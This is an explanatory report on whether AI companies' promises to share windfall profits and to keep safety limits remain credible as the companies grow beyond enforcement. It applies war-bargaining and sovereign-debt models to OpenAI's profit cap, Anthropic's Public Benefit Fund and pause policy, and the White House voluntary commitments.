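# Can AI developers bind themselves to share gains once no one can force them to?

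## Why a promise to share later gains may not bind

Several companies that develop advanced AI have promised to share part of their future profits with the public and to keep their work within stated safety limits. Passing gains from AI to people who neither own nor run the developer is usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, lists the forms it could take between countries: sharing computing power or data, widening access to AI systems, or transferring part of the proceeds. The largest potential sums are windfalls, profits so large that only an economically transformative advance in AI could produce them. Under a Windfall Clause, a developer commits in advance to donate a significant portion of any such profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled competition between firms that could sign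 one. In their model, firms gained from joining under a wide range of conditions, but they also needed reason to believe that the commitments were credible.

Timing makes that belief hard to justify. A developer makes its promise while it still needs investors, staff, customers and the tolerance of governments. It has to share the gains only after they arrive, when it may need none of them. Waiting until the facts are clearer does not help, because by then the party that is ahead has little reason to sign. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with two great powers that each hold 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds, the gamble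 is worth no more to it than a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to split the total would give each about 5,000. Both therefore gain greatly by agreeing early. Once one of them expects to get the whole 10,000, honouring the agreement would mean giving up about half of it.

The weaker side also has the most influence over the terms at the start. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which is about AI systems rather than the firms that build them, argues that the terms of a commitment device must themselves be bargained over, and that such a device is most likely to succeed while the weaker side still has leverage. But although the prospect of radical change gives the parties a reason to agree in advance, as GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* observes, it also makes it hard for them to know what they are agreeing about.

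### Sincere, enforceable and credible promises

Even if developers sincerely intend to share later gains, that intention may not last ten or twenty years, because boards and people change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls this difficulty the type shift problem in its study of how the United States might reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI against them. Even an accurate reading of someone's present intentions is little guide to what that person, or a successor, will want once overwhelming power is within reach.

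A promise is legally enforceable if a court would order whoever made it to keep it. Promises to share windfalls may not meet this test. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the longer paper, says that contracts over future income typically aren't enforceable under common law, while the paper itself calls the legal position unclear. Even if a court did order a developer to share its gains, the order would help only to the extent that the court could make the developer comply.

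*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. Game theorists also want a reason for that belief, which is that keeping the promise will be the rational choice when it falls due. This report therefore calls a promise credible when others have reason to expect the promiser to keep it because doing so will leave the promiser better off than breaking it. Sincerity and a valid contract are not enough to make a promise credible in this sense, and legal force is not necessary.

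Under the standard test, a developer pays only if the payment due, s, is no greater than L, everything it would lose by defaulting. L includes damages and the loss of customers, staff, licences and reputation. Anyone who can impose part of L is an enforcer, whether a court, government, supplier, customer or rival.

A hypothetical developer promises to share 10% of its profits. Those profits grow from $20 billion to $200 billion and then to $2 trillion, while L stays at $30 billion.

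| Profits | Payment due (s) | Cost of default (L) | Net gain from not paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $2bn | $30bn | –$28bn |
| $200bn | $20bn | $30bn | –$10bn |
| $2tn | $200bn | $30bn | +$170bn |

Suppose a developer promises to share 10% of its profits and would lose $30 billion by defaulting. It pays $2 billion when profits are $20 billion and $20 billion when they are $200 billion, but defaults once profits pass $300 billion, because it then owes more than it would lose. Its character and legal position have not changed, and its good record did not predict the default. The recipients can still hope for a settlement, since the developer would rather pay $29 billion than lose $30 billion, but they cannot expect more than $30 billion. At $2 trillion of profits, the promised 10% is therefore worth at most 1.5%.

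This argument assumes that L is fixed. If the cost of default grew with profits and stayed above a tenth of them, the promise would hold at any scale. Patell and Guest give a reason to doubt that this would happen by itself. If AI brings massive economic growth, sums that look very large today could look trivial later. They call this the power shift problem.

### Why growing power spoils promises

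The general form of the argument comes from the study of war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when fighting is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of the answers concerns a state that is growing stronger. In each period of the model, state A makes a demand, and state B either accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will rise to p₂ in the next period, where it stays. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over. B can foresee this. The most A can do to compensate B is to concede everything in the first period, and that may not be enough. B does better to attack at once whenever

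δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is B's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, B attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power and war is not too expensive.

Both states in this model know each other's motives, which never change, and neither is greedy. "Lack of trust arises here from the situation", Fearon wrote, meaning a structure of preferences and opportunities that gives one party a reason to renege. He gives the example of Russia before 1914, whose leaders feared a preventive attack by Germany and Austria and might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans. But Austria would have given way to a more aggressive policy there from a stronger Russia, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever its leaders had originally wanted, so the promise was not worth proposing.

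Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict, and put an upper limit on what a rising party can promise. Suppose two parties divide a stream of benefits worth 100. The rising party could secure 40 by force today and will be able to secure 90 tomorrow, while the other party could secure 30 today. (The example leaves aside discounting and today's small slice of the stream.) Tomorrow the rising party will not accept less than 90, so it can credibly promise the other no more than 10. The other party can get 30 by fighting now, so it fights. In general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that the parties save by not fighting. Here the shift is 50 (from 40 to 90), and the surplus is 30 (100 minus the 70 that the parties could secure by force today).

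The hypothetical developer is in the position of the rising party. It owes $200 billion, but defaulting would leave it $170 billion better off, so it can credibly promise only the remaining $30 billion.

The argument is incomplete as an account of war because, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out in *The Armed Peace*, it does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem that caused it. This gap does not affect the limit on promises, which is the part that matters for developers. The argument also has an uncomfortable implication for them: anyone who expects to lose leverage over a developer has a reason to use it early, for instance through taxes or controls that would be hard to impose later. Fearon also noted that a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because it may then escape attack. In classical European diplomacy, states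 that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason.

How much this limit matters depends on what people expect. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult when everyone is certain that one side will gain overwhelming power, and more feasible when rivals doubt that such power is possible or think it would be temporary. The same should hold for a developer, because a government that thinks the $2 trillion year is unlikely will worry less about the developer defaulting in that year.

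### What happens when states borrow

Lenders to governments have faced a version of this problem for centuries. A state that borrows abroad receives the money first and decides later whether to repay, and for most of history its foreign creditors could not directly force it to. *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) gives three reasons. No court can liquidate a country as it would a bankrupt company. States keep most of their assets at home, out of foreign creditors' reach. And under the doctrine of absolute sovereign immunity, nobody could sue a government in a foreign court.

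States' immunity from lawsuits has weakened since the 1970s. United States law does not protect a foreign state's commercial activity in the country, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that issuing bonds is commercial, according to CAIA, a professional body for investment analysts. Schumacher and colleagues counted 158 cases that creditors brought against 34 defaulting states in American and British courts between 1976 and 2010. Creditors sued in about half of debt crises in the later years of their data, up from less than a tenth in the 1980s and early 1990s.

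A government that defaults may refuse to pay, delay payment, or press its creditors to accept new bonds worth less than the old ones, but it seldom stops paying for good. *Sovereign Debt Puzzles* (Bolton, Gulati and Panizza, 2022) puts the typical haircut, the share of their claim that creditors lose, at 35% to 50%. Some defaults are hard to recognise. Colombia rescheduled its debts in the 1980s much as its neighbours did, but it presented the exchanges as voluntary and is reputed to be the one large Latin American country that kept paying. A developer could likewise avoid an open default by redefining profit or deferring a payment date.

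The test s ≤ L comes from this literature. Bolton and colleagues explain that if nobody can force a state to repay, it will repay only when it would lose more by defaulting than it owes, and lenders who understand this will lend only up to that point. But states borrow far more than the standard models allow. In those models, the fear of losing a good reputation with lenders supports almost no debt. States also default less readily than observers expect. Six defaulted in 2020, a record for one year, according to *Enough Potential Repudiation* (Gelpern and Panizza, 2022), but early in the pandemic forecasters had predicted dozens.

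Something makes states pay, and economists disagree about what it is. They can read s off a bond contract but have to infer L. Gelpern and Panizza report that default is associated with a short-term fall in economic growth of about two percentage points. However, output tends to collapse before the default and recover after it, so it is hard to say that the default caused the fall. For AI developers, sovereign repayment shows that promises can hold even when the courts behind them are weak. It also shows that no one can say much in advance about how large the loss from breaking a promise will be.

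### Where a firm differs from a state

A developer starts out much easier to coerce than a sovereign borrower. It has no sovereign immunity, and some government can reach its assets and tax, regulate or nationalise it. Gelpern and Panizza criticise economists for treating states as defective corporate debtors and overlooking their authority to write the rules for their own markets. A developer lacks that authority and has to operate under rules that a government sets.

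In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted the developer Anthropic in a dispute over who sets the terms for military use of its models. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026), a commentary, concluded that the state sets the terms when it needs the technology, though in late May the courts were still divided over the blacklisting. Fortune reported that the US government moved in June to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, another commentary, treats nationalisation as a serious option. But a government that can compel a developer may prefer to use that power for its own ends, and has no particular reason to collect money for foreigners.

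In other respects, a developer is harder to bind than a government. Most governments expect to borrow again, so the threat of losing credit gives them a reason to repay. A firm with $2 trillion of profits may never need outside finance again. Bondholders also have a strong reason to enforce a contract they paid for, while the people a developer promises to share with may have paid nothing and may not even know they are the intended recipients.

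A developer that promises a share of its profits would also be tempted to default at a different time from an ordinary borrower. An ordinary bond requires a fixed sum, which is hardest to pay in a bad year, whereas a share of profits costs the most in the best year. Gelpern and Panizza note that in models where a state's payments rise with its income, any default would come in a boom. The relevant worry about a developer is therefore that it will be so rich that it won't bother to pay, rather than the usual worry about states, which is that they will be unable to.

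### Degrees of outgrowing enforcement

Enforcers can no longer hold a developer to its promise once the developer would gain more by breaking it (s) than the most they can take away (L). In the table, this happens because s rises past a fixed L, but it can also happen because L falls.

Slow courts can be enough to stop a promise from binding. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion and faces a $30 billion penalty if it defaults. It would pay if the penalty were immediate. But if the penalty arrives only after ten years of litigation, and the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, the penalty is equivalent to about $11.6 billion when the developer decides whether to pay, so it defaults.

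Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) describes frontier models as becoming essential to national security. A government that depends on a developer's models keeps its legal powers but hurts itself by using them. If the developer sees only an even chance that the government will act, the expected penalty is $15 billion, which is less than the $20 billion it owes, so again it does not pay.

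The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough that no rival or coalition could stop its holder. The Strategist's commentary suggests that a firm might get there if AI that is good at writing software helped to build its own successor, so that a small lead multiplied. Forethought argues that reputational damage and sanctions no longer matter to a great power in that position. L is then close to zero, and even the $2 billion payment depends on goodwill. There is serious doubt about whether anyone could reach such a position. Patell and Guest point out that a state would need to bring the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below a disastrous level, and that this requires several demanding technical conditions to hold together. But a promise to share profits can fail long before anyone has that much power. The invented developer defaults on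 $200 billion while courts and governments still work as well as they ever did.

### Promises about safety

For a safety promise, s is whatever the developer loses by observing the limit, whether through delayed products, forgone revenue or falling behind competitors. The test is otherwise the same but harder to pass.

People who are owed a payment usually notice if it doesn't arrive, but a developer that skips a test or trains a model beyond an agreed limit may be the only one to know. If complying with a limit costs the developer $10 billion, and outsiders have a one in four chance of detecting a breach that carries a $30 billion penalty, the expected penalty is only $7.5 billion, so the developer does better by cheating.

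Competition puts pressure on safety promises that has no close counterpart for promises to share profits. A firm that gives away a tenth of its windfall is still very rich, but a firm that pauses for safety may lose its lead to one that does not. Bova and colleagues report that in models of competition to build transformative AI, developers face strong pressure to deploy systems before they are safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, claiming that even a company that wants to develop AI safely cannot credibly promise to maintain its standards without external enforcement. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since customers or staff might punish a breach without any formal mechanism, but they would have to find out about it first.

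Some breaches also cannot be reversed. A developer can make up for a late payment by adding interest, but no later penalty can undo a catastrophe. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings cannot hold them to a truce, however long they expect to live side by side, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

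Breaking a safety limit can also shift power directly. Powell discusses bargaining over territory such as the Golan Heights, where a state that makes a concession today is weaker in every later negotiation. Similarly, a developer that trains a more capable model than it promised may gain the means to escape the penalty, whereas withholding $200 billion would make it richer by that amount.

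## What AI developers have promised and how the promises have fared

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to share part of their gains, and sixteen companies had made safety commitments to the White House. In most cases the company could change its promise and faced no set penalty for breaking it. The main exception is OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which went ahead only after OpenAI reached a deal with two state attorneys general.

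### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors and employees would receive returns up to a cap, and everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. If OpenAI succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Much like a Windfall Clause, the cap was meant to cost investors nothing unless profits became enormous, and then to give most of those profits away.

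The cap had more legal weight than a statement of intent. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, ahead of their own financial stake. Only board members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission. But the public was not a party to the agreements and could not enforce them, so the nonprofit's own board had to defend the public's claim. OpenAI described its commitment to the mission as legal and personal, but said of the structure that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

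The cap was looser than the figure of 100 suggests. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post summarizing public information, OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that it was by then in single digits. In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. At that rate the cap doubles in about four years, and an investment that grows more slowly than 20% a year never reaches it.

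In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap altogether when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against stockholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received shares, but lost its claim on profits above the cap. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the shares at about $130 billion and said the Foundation would get more if the company reached a valuation milestone. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, says the Foundation holds 26% of the company and describes its right to further shares as a warrant of unspecified value.

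Whether the Foundation did well out of this exchange depends on how large the profits become. Suppose that under the old structure investors and staff could take at most $1 trillion between them, and the nonprofit got the rest. (The figure is invented, and the comparison leaves out the warrant and any later dilution.)

| Total value to distribute | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part at 26% |
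|---|---|---|
| $0.5tn | $0 | $0.13tn |
| $2tn | $1tn | $0.52tn |
| $10tn | $9tn | $2.6tn |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the Foundation at about $1.35 trillion. Below that, the Foundation is better off with its shares, and above it the Foundation is increasingly worse off as OpenAI gets richer. So the restructuring improved the Foundation's position if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but gave up most of its claim if OpenAI is the extraordinary success the cap was designed for.

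Before the change, OpenAI said that the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission required, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow along with the company. The terms of its fundraising support the first claim. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank had approved a $22.5 billion funding round on condition that OpenAI completed the restructuring. The cap may also have been starting to limit investors' returns. If 26% of the company was worth $130 billion, the whole was worth $500 billion, and anyone who had bought in at a valuation of $5 billion or less (and had not been diluted since) had already made 100 times their money.

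OpenAI depended on outside finance in 2025, but an investor offering $22.5 billion wanted a new structure. The investor's leverage therefore raised what OpenAI would lose by keeping the cap (s in the earlier test) without raising what it would lose by dropping it (L). This casts some doubt on the idea that developers will keep their promises for as long as they depend on other people.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reason to push the other way, since American states supervise charities. Under the original proposal of December 2024, the nonprofit's stake was a rumoured $30 billion, or roughly 9% to 19% of the company, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison. The final stake was worth more than four times as much. OpenAI's rising valuation explains part of the increase but not the larger percentage, and the attorneys general probably deserve some of the credit.

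They also obtained conditions, which OpenAI accepted in a memorandum with California's attorney general. One required the Foundation to appoint, within a year, another director who was not on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics a year after the deal, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board, and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The same critics object that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Still, OpenAI met the condition on appointing a director, which specified a number and a deadline and which an official could check.

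### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's Charter also promises that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. This promise could cost OpenAI far more than the cap. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors then received little or nothing.

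OpenAI decides whether every condition of the clause is met, including whether a rival shares its values and is close to building AGI, and no rival has a right to its help. There is no sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause, but nobody can show that OpenAI has broken it, because the company can always reply that no rival has qualified. If the clause did apply, OpenAI might have to give up most of its business to honor it, while ignoring it would cause some embarrassment and perhaps lead some staff to leave.

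It is also unclear how much the clause still matters. Investors had to accept the Charter's priority under the agreements of the capped-profit company, which the restructuring replaced. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that five principles guide its work, beginning with democratization.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, shortly before it offered shares to the public, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI. It ruled out lobbying and political giving.

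Eight days later Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement that a company must submit to the US securities regulator before listing its shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared the two documents. In the S-1, Anthropic reports that it has already contributed 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83 given in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The filing doesn't mention a stockholder vote, and Token Runner could not establish whether one took place. The condition may well have been met in the meantime, since the stockholders of a private Delaware company can usually approve a decision in writing without a meeting.

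However, Anthropic still controls the shares. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and for accounting purposes Anthropic does not count the shares as outstanding while its subsidiary holds them. Anthropic's board decides on allocations and distributions until it approves a governance structure for the fund. According to the passages that Token Runner quotes, the fund may transfer, donate or sell the shares. The board can therefore give the $70 billion away or wait, and no outside recipient yet has a claim to any of it. Giving the shares to an independent trustee with instructions to pay named beneficiaries would have been a much stronger commitment.

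The further contributions are weaker still, although they would matter most in a windfall. The S-1 sets the first milestone at $124.50, 50% above the offer price, and each later one 50% above the last. To reach a milestone, the shares must close above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and average above it over the last ten days. The board then "may, in its discretion" issue up to 2% more.

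If the board issued the maximum at every milestone, the fund would own roughly 14% of the company after a tenfold rise in the share price (five milestones) and 24% after a hundredfold rise (eleven), allowing for dilution from each new issue. At the first milestone alone, 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion. Issuing it would come at the expense of the other stockholders, and the board could decline to do so without breaking any promise. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, and the 90-day rule means no milestone can be reached before spring 2027.

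Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) collected reactions for the Associated Press in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of "playing games" by seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, called the announcement more of an intention for the future than "an act now". Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy welcomed the commitment but found the plans too abstract to assess.

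Mittendorf's description fits the announcement better than the S-1, since Anthropic had issued the shares by the time it filed the S-1. But the description is accurate about the giving, which has no timetable. A private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which on $70 billion would be $3.5 billion. An LLC has no such duty and has to disclose less. Anthropic chose this form because an LLC can do things that a charity cannot, such as make payments to individuals. Anthropic also has a small incentive to give, because it can claim a tax deduction only once the shares reach a public charity.

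Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that balance, so the intended beneficiaries could not use this duty to sue if the fund gave nothing away. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had wide leeway in how it measured public benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expected the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

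### The founders' pledge

Separately from the fund, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged when they founded the company to donate 80% of their equity, according to the October announcement. Fortune (2026) reported the pledge as 80% of their wealth, which would be a different amount for any founder with substantial other assets. About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches their donations. Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. That total includes the fund, the founders' pledges and the matching scheme, and the fund accounts for only about a quarter of it.

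Token Runner found that the matching scheme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4% of its operating costs. The founders' pledge is harder to judge. American courts sometimes enforce a written pledge to a named charity, particularly if the charity has relied on it, but a general promise to give leaves no particular charity able to sue. Each founder can also choose the recipients and the date, so one who kept the shares for decades could still claim to be keeping the promise.

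On the other hand, the founders do not need a board's approval to give, and the pledge is a percentage, so it grows with their fortunes. Whether it is kept depends on what the seven founders want in future and how much they would mind being known for breaking it.

### Commitments to the White House

The widest test of whether AI companies keep their promises concerns safety. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The government attached no penalties and created no system to monitor compliance.

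Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had complied, and 0 otherwise.

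OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system and that a thief would need in order to copy it. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

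A company that scored zero may still have kept its promises. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories, such as firms that mostly do not develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores may also be too generous, because the companies wrote all the evidence themselves and may have done some of these things without any promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public information leaves companies' actual conduct highly uncertain, and they recommend more precise commitments that outsiders can verify.

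The study found that several companies had published evidence of doing most of what they had agreed to, which counts against the most cynical view, that companies ignore any promise that carries no penalty. But most of these commitments were fairly easy to keep. A large technology company might want to test a model before release, pay people to report bugs and publish a list of the model's limitations anyway, and none of the eight commitments required a company to halt its work.

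### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. But the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now elects most of the directors. From October 2024 the policy also allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was about to reach dangerous capabilities without equivalent protections.

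In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and separately described what it thought the whole industry should do.

Anthropic took a similar line when it went public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a commentator on AI, concluded that the company would accept outside evaluators on the inside but would not otherwise slow development on its own, outside the industry-wide pacing proposals of late 2026. On this reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Mowshowitz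 criticised the filing for playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

One can object that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and that a promise to pause alone only matters when others might not pause. If Anthropic was willing to stop only when everyone else did, it should have said so at the start. Still, a pause that just hands the lead to a less careful firm adds little safety, so even a developer that cared only about safety might well have dropped the promise. If this argument is right, though, the original promise was never credible in the sense used here, because Anthropic would have had good reason to abandon it as soon as keeping it became a serious burden.

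### Changed circumstances

OpenAI and Anthropic each dropped a promise as it became harder to keep, and both explained that circumstances had changed, which was true. In 2019 OpenAI was planning to invest billions of dollars over several years, whereas by 2025 a single investor was offering it $22.5 billion at once. A nonprofit with a claim on all profits above a cap gets nothing if the company cannot afford to compete. Anthropic could similarly argue that a pause achieves nothing if the developer loses its influence over the rest of the industry.

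An opportunist would have behaved in much the same way, since any developer will want to revise a promise that becomes burdensome. Two cases are too few to tell sincere developers from insincere ones, but the cases differ in what the people who were owed something received in return. The OpenAI Foundation got shares worth $130 billion in a deal that public officials had reviewed. This looks rather like the exchange of old bonds for new ones after a government default. The public got only reports in exchange for Anthropic's commitment to pause, and no outsider had to agree to the change.

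When the two companies made these revisions, courts and governments could still have imposed large penalties on them, but the promises contained little to enforce. The table shows where each promise stood in December 2026, or when it ended.

| Promise | Legal form | Who can alter it | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: returns above a cap go to the nonprofit (2019–2025) | Agreements with investors and staff | OpenAI's board and its investors, subject to state attorneys general | Legal claim by the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company |
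| OpenAI: Foundation's 26% stake and control | Shares, a warrant and a memorandum with California's attorney general | OpenAI and the Foundation, subject to the attorneys general | Possible action by the attorneys general |
| OpenAI: assist a rival close to AGI | Published charter | OpenAI | Loss of reputation and perhaps staff |
| Anthropic: 5% of shares for public benefit | Shares in an LLC that Anthropic owns | Anthropic's board | Loss of reputation; possibly a suit by stockholders |
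| Anthropic: up to 2% more at each milestone | Power that the board may choose to use | Anthropic's board | None, since declining is not a breach |
| Anthropic's founders: donate 80% of their equity | Personal pledge | Each founder | Loss of reputation |
| Sixteen companies: White House commitments | Voluntary public statements | Each company | No set penalty; bad publicity |
| Anthropic: pause if safety measures fall behind (2023–February 2026) | Company policy | Anthropic's board | Loss of reputation and perhaps staff |

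## Reputation as a reason to keep paying

For several of the promises AI developers have made, the main penalty for a breach would be a loss of reputation. Economists who study government debt have argued for more than forty years about whether that penalty is enough to make borrowers pay. The answer depends on what the borrower still needs from other people, and a very rich developer might need little.

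### What a borrower loses when lenders shut it out

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, considered a country whose income rises and falls. It would rather consume about the same amount every year than live well after a good harvest and badly after a poor one, so it borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. No court can make it repay. But if it refuses, lenders never lend to it again, and it has to get through every later bad year on its own income. The country repays if

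u(y − d) + βV(good standing) ≥ u(y) + βV(exclusion)

Here y is the country's income this year and d is the repayment due. The function u turns a year's consumption into wellbeing, and each extra unit of consumption adds less wellbeing than the one before. V(good standing) is the value, from next year onwards, of being able to borrow, and V(exclusion) is the value over the same period of being unable to. The weight β, between 0 and 1, is how much the country cares about next year relative to this one. By defaulting, the country gains u(y) − u(y − d) now and loses β times the difference between V(good standing) and V(exclusion). That loss is L from the earlier test, measured in wellbeing instead of dollars.

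Suppose income alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones, the interest rate is 10%, β is 0.9 and u is the natural logarithm. The country borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 11 in each good year, so it consumes 109 in good years and 90 in bad ones. If it defaults, it consumes 120 and 80. Keeping the 11 raises this year's wellbeing by 0.096 (ln 120 − ln 109), but losing access to credit lowers discounted future wellbeing by 0.148, so the country repays. If lenders doubled the loan to 20, the country would owe 22. It would gain 0.203 by defaulting and lose 0.194, so it would default. The largest repayment it would make is about 21.

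Eaton and Gersovitz called this limit a credit ceiling and argued that it is higher for countries whose income varies more, at least when the variation is predictable. With the same β and interest rate, a country whose income alternated between 102 and 98 would have so little use for credit that it would not repay any loan.

They also thought that rapidly growing countries may have less reason to repay, because such countries do not expect to borrow again after repayment falls due. A country that planned to borrow for some years and then never again would repudiate its debts as soon as it had to pay out more than it received. Lenders who understood this would never lend to it. An AI developer that collects money and goodwill for a decade and owes its largest payments afterwards looks a lot like this borrower.

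Economists who use the model today seldom treat lost credit as the only penalty for default. *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* (Tomz and Wright 2013) sets out the standard version, in which a defaulter has some chance each year of regaining access to credit but also loses part of its output while it is in default. Even with this added penalty, simulations rarely produce debts above 10% of national income, whereas the actual debts of 72 low- and middle-income countries peaked at around 40% in 1987.

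### The borrower with savings

A country could also protect itself against bad years by saving. Eaton and Gersovitz thought default would make this difficult, because creditors might seize whatever the country held abroad. The country could still store gold, which pays no interest, or build irrigation dams.

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that under fairly general conditions, a reputation for repayment cannot support any lending to a small country if, after defaulting, the country can still save at the market rate of interest and buy insurance by paying in advance.

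The country in the example shows why. It owes 11 in a good year. It refuses to pay, puts 10 into an account that earns 10%, and consumes 110. The next year is bad, so it withdraws 11 and consumes 91. It can repeat this for as long as it likes.

| What the country does | Consumption in good years | Consumption in bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Repays 11, then borrows 10 | 109 | 90 |
| Defaults and does not save | 120 | 80 |
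| Defaults and saves 10 in each good year | 110 | 91 |

If the country defaults and then saves, it has 1 more every year than if it repays. It gets the same protection against bad years but no longer pays interest.

The argument works for any pattern of lending and repayment. Call the highest debt that the country would ever reach D\*, and the debt it would have had in year t if it had kept paying Dₜ. The country defaults when its debt is at D\*, and from then on it keeps a balance of D\* − Dₜ in its own account. Since Dₜ never exceeds D\*, the balance never falls below zero, and the country never needs a loan. In years when it would have repaid its lenders, it makes a deposit slightly smaller than the repayment. In years when it would have borrowed, it withdraws slightly more than the loan. With an interest rate of r, the difference is

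rD\* / (1 + r)

in every year. In the example D\* is 11 and r is 10%, which gives the extra 1.

Lenders cannot solve the problem by lending less. If they lower the ceiling, the country stops paying when its debt reaches the new, lower peak. Lenders who foresee this will not lend that much either, and the same reasoning rules out every smaller loan.

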